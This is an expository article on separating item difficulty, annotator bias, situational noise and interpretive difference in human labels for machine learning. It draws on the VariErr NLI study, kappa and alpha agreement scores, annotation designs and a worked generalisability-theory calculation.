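# Separating item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise in human labels

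## What a measurement-error model says about a human label

Human labels are the categories and ratings that people assign to texts, images and other material for training or testing machine-learning models. People often label the same item differently. A measurement-error model treats each label as a true value plus an error, and splits the error into parts that come from the item, the person labeling it and the occasion.

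An item from the VariErr dataset shows why the split matters. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether a first sentence makes a second one true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In the first sentence, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. In the second, preprints can cost as much as five dollars. One annotator chose entailment. Two chose neutral, explaining that the first sentence gives no maximum price. One chose contradiction, writing that the context says cents, not dollars.

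A reader might explain this split in four ways. The pair may be hard for anyone because both sentences contain a 5, once in cents and once in dollars. The annotator who chose entailment may label carelessly throughout. Or that annotator may usually be careful but have misread this pair at the end of a long session. The annotators may also understand the task differently. Someone who takes "as low as 5 or 6 cents" to convey the usual price range has a reason to call a five-dollar price a contradiction, while someone who goes by the literal wording does not. The four labels fit all of these explanations, but a project manager would rewrite the item in the first case, retrain the annotator in the second, shorten the sessions in the third and keep more than one label in the fourth.

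### True value, error and reliability

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, build their account of labelling on the classical measurement-error model:

$$Y_{it} = \mu_i + \epsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the answer that person $i$ gives on occasion $t$, $\mu_i$ is that person's true value, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is the error on that occasion. In their example, a survey respondent reports twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week. The true value is 3, but the respondent says 2 the first time and 4 the second, so the errors are −1 and +1. Another respondent's true value might be 0, and the survey is meant to measure that difference between people.

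Reliability is the share of the variance in observed values that comes from true values. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the test-theory version, in which an observed score $X$ equals a true score $T$ plus an error $E$, and reliability is the variance of $T$ divided by the variance of $X$. If true viewing hours have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. If the same question goes to people who all watch about three hours, with a true variance of 0.25, reliability falls to 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, even though their memory is no worse and the error variance is still 1. Averaging four independent answers per person would cut the error variance to 0.25 and raise reliability to 0.5.

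Labelling needs one change to this model. Surveys usually ask people about themselves, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, point out, while labelling tasks more often ask for a judgment on an object outside the annotator. Chew and colleagues therefore attach the truth to the item:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

The subscript $i$ now stands for the annotator and $j$ for the item. In the television survey, differences between people were the signal. Here, as long as each item has one correct label for everyone, the signal is the differences between items, and differences between annotators are error. Part of that error can be seen in annotators' disagreements, because any number of them can label the same photograph, whereas few people can report on a stranger's viewing habits. However, Eckman and colleagues note that asking which of two chatbot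 responses is better resembles asking an opinion question in a survey.

### Three parts of the error

Chew and colleagues split the error into item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise:

$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

The subscripts carry the definitions. Item difficulty $\beta_j$ has only the item's subscript, so it is the same for every annotator on every occasion. Annotator bias $\rho_i$ goes with one person from item to item. Situational noise $\sigma_{ijt}$ has all three subscripts and takes a new value each time someone labels something. (The letter $\sigma$ stands here for the noise itself and not, as it usually does, for a standard deviation.)

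Chew and colleagues illustrate the terms with two annotators who each label a claim twice. For annotator bias, they use the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. One annotator marks it true both times, and the other, who lacks medical knowledge, marks it false both times. For situational noise, they use the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, which one annotator marks true twice and the other marks true and then false. For item difficulty, they use the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. In the caption, they describe both annotators as making the same mistake, but the labels in the illustration show one annotator wrong twice and the other right twice, which is the pattern of annotator bias. If item difficulty were the only source of error, both annotators would give the same wrong label both times.

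Averaging the labels for item $j$ over many annotators reduces situational noise, and it also reduces annotator bias if the biases centre on zero. The average then approaches $\mu_j + \beta_j$. Survey researchers rely on the same cancellation when they spread interviews over many interviewers, each of whom shifts the answers a little, and Eckman and colleagues apply that model to labelling. Averaging does not reduce item difficulty. If a sentence pair misleads nearly everyone, a hundred annotators will produce a firm majority for the wrong label. A bias shared by the whole annotator pool also remains, because the biases then do not centre on zero.

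### When the correct label may differ between annotators

Everything so far assumes a shared truth. For offensiveness or sentiment that assumption may fail, so Chew and colleagues let each annotator have an individual truth $\mu_{ij}$, made up of the shared truth and an interpretive difference $\delta_{ij}$:

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_j + \delta_{ij}$$

The full conceptual model then reads

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

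where $f$ stands for whatever process turns these quantities into a category. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) describes two simpler positions: an objective model, in which labels are noisy judgments, and a subjective model, in which every label is valid and the variation reflects real differences across the population. Both are special cases of the equation. Setting every $\delta_{ij}$ to zero gives the first, and removing the three error terms gives the second.

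Chew and colleagues use the remark "You're being ridiculous" as an example of an interpretive difference. One annotator labels it offensive twice, the other labels it not offensive twice, and both stand by their labels on later review. With "Whatever you say, boss," both annotators consider such sarcasm offensive, but one misses it both times and later rejects those labels. In both cases each annotator is consistent and the two disagree, so the labels alone don't distinguish the cases.

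| Component | Annotator A, two occasions | Annotator B, two occasions | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong | Other annotators also err on this item |
| Annotator bias | right, right | wrong, wrong | B errs in the same way on other items |
| Situational noise | right, right | right, wrong | B's lapses do not recur on the same items |
| Interpretive difference | offensive, offensive | not offensive, not offensive | B stands by the label, and B's other labels show no general lean |

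Annotator bias and interpretive difference cannot be fully separated, even with plenty of data. Chew and colleagues attribute the dispute over "ridiculous" to different thresholds for offensiveness, but they also count stricter and more permissive labelling styles among the stable annotator tendencies. A threshold that one person applies to every comment fits both descriptions. The model has the same ambiguity, because adding a constant to all of one annotator's $\delta_{ij}$ and subtracting it from that annotator's $\rho_i$ leaves the predicted labels unchanged on an additive scale. From the labels, an analyst can recover only the part of an interpretive difference that varies from item to item. Whether to correct an annotator's general lean as a bias or respect it as a view depends on the task.

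### From a sum of components to a probability

"Offensive" is not a number, and nobody can add −0.6 to it. Chew and colleagues therefore form the sum on a hidden scale, the annotator's propensity to give the correct label:

$$Y^*_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

A link function converts the propensity into a probability. With the logistic link, the hidden scale is the log-odds scale. The odds of a correct label are its probability divided by the probability of an incorrect one, so a probability of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 2.2 in this example. Log-odds of $x$ correspond to a probability of $e^x/(1+e^x)$. Mood notes in *Logistic regression* that log-odds can take any value, while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

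This example starts with an ordinary item that an average annotator labels correctly nine times in ten, then changes one circumstance at a time. The component values are invented.

| Step | Change in log-odds | Running total | Probability of a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary item, average annotator | – | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| Harder item | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Less reliable annotator | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
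| A good day | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

Adding effects on the log-odds scale multiplies the odds. The harder item multiplies them by 0.37, the annotator by 0.55 and the good day by 1.22, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 2.2 to 1. Chew and colleagues write that the components combine multiplicatively on the "probability/odds scale", but strictly this is true only of the odds.

In the hidden sum, the shared truth $\mu_j$ is now a starting level rather than a label such as "false". Because $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ carry the same subscript, the analyst can estimate only their total from the data. The analyst also has to decide which label is correct before defining the outcome "correct". A hard item has a negative value here because the outcome is a correct label, but it has a positive value in a model of errors, including those that Chew and colleagues fit to VariErr.

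The same shift in log-odds changes a probability more near 0.50 than near 0 or 1. A shift of −1 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.27, a fall of 23 percentage points, but the fall is 13 points from 0.90 and only 3 from 0.98. This is because the slope of the logistic curve, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 at 0.50 and about 0.02 at 0.98. If an annotator almost never errs on easy items, a bias will therefore change few of their labels on those items.

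A constant difference between annotators in log-odds can produce very different gaps in raw accuracy. Suppose annotator B sits exactly 1 below annotator A in log-odds on every item. On easy items A scores 98 percent and B 95; on contested items A scores 50 percent and B 27. The gap grows from 3 points to 23 even though the model contains no interpretive difference, so an analyst comparing raw accuracies could wrongly conclude that B has a special problem with contested items, such as reading them differently. *Educational Measurement* (2026) warns more generally that a nonlinear change of score scale can lead to markedly different results and interpretations. An analyst should look for interactions between annotators and items on the log-odds scale before interpreting a gap in percentages.

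Random effects let an analyst estimate how much each source contributes. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a study of how people judge syllogisms, describes a random factor as one whose levels are treated as a sample from a larger population. In labelling, the annotators are treated as a sample of everyone the project might have hired, and the items as a sample of all those it might have drawn. Each annotator gets a random intercept, which is an offset from the overall log-odds. The analyst assumes that these offsets are normally distributed around zero, and their variance is the annotators' variance component. A component of 0.25 means a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average annotator is right 90 percent of the time, annotators one standard deviation below and above average are right about 85 and 94 percent of the time. With only four annotators, the analyst has only four offsets from which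 to estimate that spread.

### Where the ideas come from

The additive model began with the marking of student essays. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that an essay's true mark is the average of the marks competent critics give it, and that each critic's distance from this average is error. The true mark is a property of the essay, just as the true value in labelling is a property of the item. Later test theory treated the true score as a property of the person taking the test.

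Two branches of test theory supply most of the machinery. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and co-workers developed, replaces the single error term with one term for each source of variation and for each combination of sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models as raters, spells out what the components mean: a rater's main effect is severity, which moves all scores up or down, while the interaction between raters and responses measures how far raters reorder the responses. A severe rater who scores everything therefore leaves the ranking intact and distorts only the absolute scores. Item response theory supplies the logistic form. In the version that Peh and colleagues set out, the probability of success is

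$$\frac{1}{1+\exp[-a(\theta-b)]}$$

with $\theta$ for the person's ability, $b$ for the item's difficulty and $a$ for how sharply the item separates able from less able people. Fix $a$ at 1, read $\rho_i$ for $\theta$ and $-\beta_j$ for $b$, and the result is the core of the propensity equation. Chew and colleagues thus assume that every item separates good annotators from poor ones equally well.

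Survey research contributed the study of interviewer effects and of why respondents take shortcuts. Crowdsourcing research produced methods for the common case in which nobody knows the true labels. Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate true labels and annotators' error rates together, and a 2009 model called GLAD added item difficulty.

### What a single agreement score leaves out

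Most annotation projects report an agreement score instead. The best known is Cohen's kappa for two annotators, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each category. By the same guide's rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

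Suppose two annotators label 100 comments and agree on 90. If each marks half of the comments as offensive, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If each marks only five, with no overlap, chance agreement is 0.905 and kappa is about −0.05. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a real case like this, in which two annotators rated summaries of legal reasoning and gave nearly every one a 4 or a 5. The paper concludes that kappa in such data "measures the rarity of disagreement rather than its substance". On one dimension both annotators gave a 5 throughout, which left variance-based statistics undefined. The television survey had the same problem, because even small errors make up most of the variance when true values barely differ.

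Even when categories are balanced, kappa can be identical whether ten disagreements in 100 comments come from ten hard comments, one annotator's lower bar for offence or scattered lapses. Variance components can separate these causes if the project has enough annotators and repeated labels. Mistaking one cause for another can harm annotators. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites research on annotation managers who treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay many annotators, when widespread low agreement more likely pointed to unclear instructions or to items that nobody could label.

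Harvey and colleagues separate those last two causes because better instructions fix the first but don't help with the second. Both count as item difficulty in the decomposition. A large item component therefore points an analyst to the items, but only reading them shows which remedy applies.

Agreement also rises when annotators make the same mistake, which is why Harvey and colleagues reject it as evidence that labels are correct. The decomposition includes shared mistakes in $\beta_j$, but an analyst can detect them only by comparing the labels with a truth that does not come from the same annotators' answers. Edgeworth defines the truth as the mean judgment, so under his definition critics cannot all err in the same direction.

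## Deciding what counts as a labelling error

Before fitting any model, an analyst has to decide, as Edgeworth did, what a label has to depart from to count as wrong. Chew and colleagues tried two definitions of error on the same labels from the VariErr dataset. When they counted departures from a consensus label as errors, items accounted for most of the variation that their model could trace to a source, but when they counted labels that annotators themselves later rejected, annotators accounted for almost all of it.

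In everyday use, an error is a failure to do the task as instructed, and Harvey and colleagues define it the same way. They distinguish errors from unclear instructions, items that nobody could label, labels that depend on personal values, and the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model answering a question about human preferences. The researchers they interviewed mostly blamed errors on fatigue or on shortcuts such as judging sentiment by keywords. An analyst can sometimes spot an error directly. For example, "strawberry" is the wrong label for a photograph of a tree, even if nobody knows the species. But analysts usually can't tell from a label how the annotator arrived at it, so they use one of four substitutes.

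| A label is an error if | What the analyst needs | What the analyst assumes | What the definition inflates |
|---|---|---|---|
| it differs from the consensus label | Several labels per item | One truth, which most annotators find | Item difficulty, where an item has two defensible readings |
| it differs from an outside answer | An expert or a reliable record | The outside source is right and answered the same question | Item difficulty, where the outside answer is wrong |
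| its author later rejects it | A second round with the same annotators | People recognise their own slips and admit them | Annotator bias, because some people reject their own labels more readily |
| other annotators reject it | Verdicts from several peers | Peers can recognise a valid reading that they do not share | Annotator bias, for anyone with unusual views or severe judges |

Suppose a comment has two defensible readings and four annotators split three to one. The consensus definition counts the dissenter as wrong, so a difference in interpretation enters the model as item difficulty. But if a comment misleads all four into giving the same wrong label, the analyst records no error, so the hardest items can look like the easiest. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) also warn about the word "bias" in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*. An annotator far from the group's average is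 biased in the statistical sense. But if that annotator belongs to the community the comment is about and knows its context better, the group's average may be what reflects any prejudice.

An outside expert's answers can expose mistakes that annotators share, but the expert may have answered a different question. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked medical experts and crowdworkers which relation a sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence mentions the first physician to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked haemophilia as the cause because they knew it was, although the sentence doesn't say so. The crowdworkers, who read more literally, marked no relation. If the experts' answer is treated as correct, every careful reader is marked wrong, and a model will estimate that the item is difficult. The experts also agreed with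 one another on only 30 percent of the sentences, so which labels count as errors depends heavily on which expert supplies the answers.

Self-rejection avoids both problems, but the error rates it produces depend on the reviewers' honesty as well as the quality of the labels. If two annotators each mislabel 10 items in 100, and one later admits nine of these mistakes while the other admits three, their recorded error rates are 9 and 3 percent, and the more honest annotator appears three times as careless. Self-rejection also tends to miss errors caused by item difficulty, because an item that misled someone once may well mislead them again.

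### The VariErr study

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr to separate errors from legitimate variation. They drew 500 sentence pairs at random from part of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 crowdworkers labelled each pair. ChaosNLI includes only pairs that earlier annotators had disagreed on, so VariErr's error rates do not apply to ordinary items.

In the first round, Weber-Genzel and three master's students in computational linguistics each spent about 26 hours annotating the 500 items. They could give an item more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. The researchers set aside 331 answers of "I don't know", which left 1,933 label-explanation pairs.

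The second round began at least a month later. Each annotator saw all the explanations for an item together, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. The four annotators each judged all 1,933 label-explanation pairs, giving 7,732 judgments. A pair counts as self-validated if its author answers yes, and as peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators do. Authors upheld 1,712 pairs (88.6 percent) and peers upheld 1,601 (82.8 percent).

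Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error only if none of the annotators who chose it stands by their own explanation for it. One item concerns Jesuits who made little effort to convert people in Asia. All four annotators chose contradiction, but one also chose entailment, explaining that "the speaker does not understand". The item has no speaker, and all four judges, including the annotator who wrote the explanation, rejected it, so the entailment label counts as an error.

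By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels that the 500 items received were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also write that 37.6 percent of the items, or 188, "are self-identified as errors". Their definition cannot produce that figure, since 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items. They probably counted every item with at least one explanation that its author did not uphold.

Agreement between the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 before validation to 0.50 after self-validation and 0.69 after peer validation. Alpha corrects for chance as kappa does but works for any number of annotators, and here it also gives partial credit for overlapping sets of labels. The increase in agreement is weak evidence that the discarded labels were wrong, because discarding whatever the other annotators reject tends to raise agreement even if every discarded label was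 defensible.

Authors and peers often rejected different labels. Authors did not uphold 61 of their neutral pairs, but peers accepted 35 of these. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also ranked the 878 labels by the number of yes votes from peers. Among the 100 labels with the fewest, authors had rejected 47 of their own, compared with about 15 expected by chance. The two definitions therefore overlap, but authors stood by the other 53 labels.

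### One item under each definition

In one VariErr item, the first sentence states that students of human misery can savor its underlying sadness, and the second that they will be delighted to see how sad it is. Annotator 2 chose entailment because savoring implies delight. Annotators 1 and 3 chose neutral because the students might not be delighted. Annotator 4 chose contradiction, reasoning that "savor" means to understand, not to enjoy.

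Neutral is the most common label. It is also the consensus under the rule of Chew and colleagues, who take the label whose explanations received the most yes judgments in total: four for neutral, two for entailment and none for contradiction. They also use an adjusted version of the consensus definition that takes account of whether authors uphold their own explanations. VariErr has no outside answer key, which leaves these verdicts on each annotator's label:

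| Annotator and label | Consensus | Adjusted consensus | Author's own review | Peers' review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neutral | correct | error | error | correct |
| 2, entailment | error | error | correct | error |
| 3, neutral | correct | correct | correct | error |
| 4, contradiction | error | correct | error | error |

Every annotator is right in some columns and wrong in others. The oddest entry is the "correct" for annotator 4, whose explanation nobody accepted, including annotator 4. The adjusted version counts a label that differs from the consensus as an error only if its explanation makes sense. Annotator 4's label differs from the consensus, but it counts as correct because its explanation was rejected.

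The peers also reached opposite verdicts on the two neutral labels, even though both explanations received the same four judgments, no from annotators 1 and 2 and yes from annotators 3 and 4. The verdicts differ because the peer rule leaves out the vote of whoever wrote the explanation. Annotator 1 wrote the first explanation, so it has two yes votes out of three and passes. The second was written by annotator 3 and fails with one out of three. In a pool of four, every annotator faces a different panel, and a severe judge sits on every panel except the one for their own labels. Differences in how severely annotators judge can therefore look like differences in how accurately they label.

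### Can annotators judge their own labels?

Annotator 1 may not have made a mistake on this item. In the second round, annotator 1 rejected both neutral explanations and accepted annotator 2's argument for entailment. Annotator 1 may have noticed a misreading, or may have been persuaded to switch from one defensible label to another. VariErr cannot distinguish these possibilities, because every judge saw all the explanations at once.

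*EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) made the missing comparison with language models instead of people. Four models wrote explanations for VariErr items and scored each explanation from 0 to 1, first on its own and then alongside the model's other explanations for the same item. All four gave lower scores when the alternatives were included, and the larger Llama model's average fell from 0.85 to 0.65. People may react differently, especially since the models had written explanations for nearly every possible label, including bad ones. A labelling project could test this by having annotators review their labels alone before showing them anyone else's reasons.

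Annotators also accepted their own explanations more readily than their peers did. The figures of 88.6 and 82.8 percent can't be compared directly, because a pair needed only its author's vote to pass the first check but two of three peer votes to pass the second. If peers voted independently, each would have to accept only about 74 percent of pairs for 82.8 percent to pass. Peers could have accepted at most 88.5 percent, slightly less than the authors, if every pair that passed had three yes votes and every pair that failed had one. This difference need not reflect leniency, since authors may understand their own terse explanations better.

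A further weakness is that annotators were asked whether an explanation made sense, which is a lower bar than whether the label was right. In another item, Tommy brings a picture down with terrific force "on his head" as someone steps across a threshold, and the second sentence claims that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators chose entailment, and one of them also chose neutral because the head might belong to another man. All three then accepted all of these explanations. But if it is unclear whose head the picture hit, the second sentence does not follow. The entailment label passes the consensus, self-validation and peer tests, yet it may still be a shared misreading.

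Zuo and colleagues also tested what happens when self-rejected labels are removed. They trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to predict how 100 crowdworkers would divide their labels on other ChaosNLI items. Removing the self-rejected labels made the predictions worse. Their KL divergence from the crowd's answers, which is zero for a perfect match, rose from about 0.17 to 0.25 for both models. This is a good reason not to clean data this way when the aim is to predict a crowd. It is weaker evidence that the removed labels were right, because the crowd's answers contain slips too, and because the training data gave equal weight to every label left on an item, so removing one of two labels turned an even split into 100% for the other.

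### How much disagreement is error?

Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She accepts that a single truth makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether "learn" is a verb. A dissenting label there is almost certainly a mistake. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite research in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. Inconsistency that frequent must also produce disagreement between annotators.

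Researchers who defend annotator disagreement still need to define error. Aroyo and Welty hold that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative", but they still mark a worker as low quality if that worker regularly disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other worker. Fleisig and colleagues expect limited use of perspectivist methods, which treat differences between annotators as information, until researchers can remove noise without removing disagreement. They think one promising method is to include control items on which no reasonable person could disagree.

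The view that annotators can legitimately disagree rests partly on expert review. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, asked three linguists with doctorates to examine conflicting part-of-speech tags, such as "social" in "social media" tagged as an adjective or a noun. The linguists judged only about 20 percent of the conflicts to be real errors. Nine linguistics faculty members then chose their preferred analysis for ten of the examples, and disagreed on eight. For preference data, *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two datasets in which over 30 percent of examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were due purely to error. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research from seven conferences, go furthest and call it a "positivistic fallacy" to treat disagreement as technical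 noise.

The part-of-speech result is compatible with the claim that disagreement on a well-specified task is mostly error, because Plank and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no guidelines for hard cases. If they had given a rule that "social" is an adjective here, one of the two tags would have been an error.

The dispute is therefore about what such a rule achieves. Aroyo and Welty argue that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels. In their example, Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital". One project's guidelines treated geographic relations as static, so annotators had to record her as located in the capital, although on one clear reading she has left it. An annotator who follows that rule makes no error in Harvey and colleagues' sense, but the label may still misdescribe the sentence. Conversely, annotators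 can disagree on a question that looks well specified. Plank uses whether an image contains a bird as an example of a question with a single true answer, but Fleisig and colleagues cite a study in which annotators disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) avoids classing observed variation as signal or noise at the outset. Results from VariErr support that caution. Its 500 items received 878 different labels, 378 more than one per item. Annotators rejected 129 of their own labels, about a third of that surplus, while their peers rejected 236, about three fifths. (The shares are approximate because a rejection can also remove an item's only label.) Most of the disagreement therefore looks legitimate if we trust the annotators' verdicts on their own labels, but looks like error if we trust their peers. An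 analyst with both sets of verdicts should code the errors both ways and report which variance components change.

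## Collecting labels so that the components can be told apart

Once an analyst has defined an error, whether they can find its cause depends on who labelled which items and how often. A project with a budget for 3,000 labels can buy one label for each of 3,000 comments or have 30 people label the same 100 comments, but analysts can answer different questions with each set.

A component is identifiable if an analyst could work out its size from unlimited labels collected in the same pattern, or design. The table lists five designs.

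| Design | What an analyst can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One label per item | Annotator bias, if each annotator labels many randomly assigned items | Item differences, interpretive difference and situational noise |
| Several annotators per item, with a new group for each item | Item differences | Annotator bias, interpretive difference and situational noise |
| Crossed: every annotator labels every item | Item differences; annotator bias | Interpretive difference and situational noise |
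| Crossed with repeats | Item differences; annotator bias; interpretive difference; situational noise | Nothing beyond the item's truth and difficulty |
| Crossed with mutual validation | In the labels, the same as in a crossed design; in the verdicts, effects of the item, the labeler and the judge, and relational alignment | Interpretive difference and situational noise in the labels |

"Item differences" always means truth and difficulty together. "Annotator bias" includes any general lean in how a person reads the task.

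Even one label per item can reveal annotator bias. Suppose each annotator labels 500 randomly chosen comments, and one marks 30 percent as offensive while everyone else marks about 10 percent. That annotator has a lower threshold for calling a comment offensive. But nobody can tell whether a particular comment was marked offensive because of its content or because of the annotator's mood. If annotators choose their own comments, even the gap between 30 and 10 percent may come from differences between the comments.

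When each item gets a new group of annotators, the annotators are "nested" within items. An item's average may then be high because the item deserves it or because its annotators happened to be severe. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark) therefore combines the annotator's effect, the annotator's reaction to the particular item and random error into a single term. With more factors, nesting leaves more components that can't be estimated separately. *Identifying Sources of Disagreement* (Bayerl and Paul, 2007) counts seven variance components in a fully crossed study of three factors, but only five when one factor is nested in another.

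Having every annotator label every item is often too expensive. Partial overlap also works if annotators are assigned to items at random. In an example from *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025), six assistants rate 60 videos, with two assistants per video, and the overlaps link their ratings.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) combines partial overlap with repeats. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Some "catch" pairs contained the same response twice, so their correct rating was known. Annotators often disagreed with each other about similarity of meaning (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33), but each gave highly consistent ratings to repeated pairs. Without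 the repeats, an analyst might have attributed the low agreement to carelessness.

In mutual validation, which VariErr used, the number of verdicts grows with the square of the number of annotators. If each of four annotators writes one label with an explanation per item and judges all four labels, an item needs 16 verdicts. With 30 annotators, it needs 900. A project that wants both many annotators and verdicts must therefore show each judge only a sample of the others' labels.

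### Two sums that labels alone cannot split

In a crossed design without repeats, every annotator labels every item once, and the occasion $t$ takes only one value. For a numerical rating, the additive model becomes

$$Y_{ij} = (\mu_j + \beta_j) + \rho_i + (\delta_{ij} + \sigma_{ij})$$

Each pair of brackets holds two terms with the same subscripts. Adding 1 to $\delta_{ij}$ and subtracting 1 from $\sigma_{ij}$ leaves the label unchanged, so no analysis of these labels can determine how much of the sum is interpretive difference and how much is situational noise, however many annotators and items there are.

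A second label from the same annotator for the same item splits this sum. Truth, difficulty, annotator bias and interpretive difference are the same on both occasions, so they cancel when the analyst subtracts one label from the other:

$$Y_{ij1} - Y_{ij2} = \sigma_{ij1} - \sigma_{ij2}$$

When an annotator labels the same item twice, the variance of the difference between the two labels is twice the noise variance, because each label has its own independent noise. Half the average squared difference between repeats therefore estimates the noise variance. If single labels leave a remaining variance of 0.67 and the repeats give a noise variance of 0.40, the other 0.27 is interpretive difference.

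The cancellation requires the second label to be independent of the first, so the interval between repeats matters. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found an extreme failure of independence while using language models as annotators. Anand requested three scores for each answer, but in 99.8 percent of the repeats the software relaying the requests initially returned a stored copy of an earlier response, so the estimated noise variance was zero. A human annotator who remembers the first label and repeats it has the same effect on the estimate.

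Scoring one label in two ways does not create a repeat either. Chew and colleagues treat their two versions of the consensus error as two "trials" of each VariErr label, but no annotator labelled an item twice, so the difference between the trials comes from the scoring rule. They acknowledge in general terms that the components can be confounded when there are few annotators, few repeats or little crossing.

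Repeated ratings can't separate the two terms of the other sum, $\mu_j + \beta_j$. Suppose a comment deserves a 4 for offensiveness, but an obscure joke leads everyone to rate it one point too low. Another comment deserves a 3, and nobody misreads it. Both will average 3, no matter how many people rate them or how often.

The analyst can tell these two comments apart with an outside answer. If an expert has established that the true ratings are 4 and 3, subtracting them from the averages gives difficulties of −1 and 0. When the labels are categories, the analyst marks each label right or wrong against the outside answer, and differences in error rates between items then reflect difficulty.

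The analyst can also drop the assumption that difficulty only shifts labels up or down. If people guess more on hard items, the labels for those items will be more scattered. Ratings of 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 5 have the same average, but the second set suggests a harder item. The GLAD model uses a related idea, that answers come closer to guesses as items get harder. However, the spread of labels reveals only difficulty that affects people unevenly, so the comment with the obscure joke would still look easy. Labels can also spread widely because two groups confidently read the item in different ways.

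### Generalisability theory worked by hand

Generalisability theory treats the collected labels as a sample from all those the project could equally well have collected, for example from other annotators or on other days. A first study estimates the variance components. A second calculation, called a decision study, uses these estimates to predict, without new labels, how reliable the results would be with different numbers of annotators, items or repeats.

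Suppose three annotators rate how offensive four comments are, from 1 to 5.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C | Item average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Comment 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Comment 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Comment 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Annotator average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The calculation starts with the remainder. If only items and annotators affected the ratings, each rating would equal the item's average plus the annotator's average minus the overall average of 3. For comment 2, this predicts ratings of 4, 3 and 2 from A, B and C. The actual ratings are 4, 4 and 1, so B is one point above the prediction and C is one point below. On comment 4, B is one point below and C is one point above. The other eight ratings match their predictions. The four squared deviations add up to 4. Dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6, the number of deviations that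 can vary freely once the averages are fixed, gives a remainder variance of 0.67.

The item averages are 4, 3, 2 and 3, and their variance is also 0.67. This includes a third of the remainder's variance, or 0.22, because each average is taken over three ratings. Subtracting that leaves an item variance of 0.44. Severity doesn't affect this estimate because the same three people rated every comment.

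The annotator averages are 4, 3 and 2, with a variance of 1.00. Each is an average of four ratings, so this variance includes a quarter of the remainder variance, or 0.17. Subtracting that leaves a variance of 0.83 for annotators.

| Component | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.44 | 23% |
| Annotators | 0.83 | 43% |
| Remainder | 0.67 | 34% |

The entire remainder comes from B's and C's labels on comments 2 and 4. They may have made mistakes, or they may disagree about these two comments for good reasons. Without repeated labels, an analyst can report only the 0.67.

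This calculation depends on knowing who gave each rating. Without the annotators' names, the analyst would have to treat the twelve ratings as if they came from twelve people. The average variance within a comment is 1.5, and a third of that is 0.5, so the estimate for items would be 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17 instead of 0.44. This is too low because the analyst would be subtracting differences in severity that never affected the comparison between comments. In simulations by ten Hove and colleagues, an analysis that ignored which annotator gave which rating consistently underestimated how well annotators agree on the order of items.

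### Ranking items and scoring them

To rank the comments by average rating, the analyst needs to worry only about the remainder, since severity leaves the order intact. If $n$ annotators rate every item, the reliability of the ranking is

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{rem}}/n}$$

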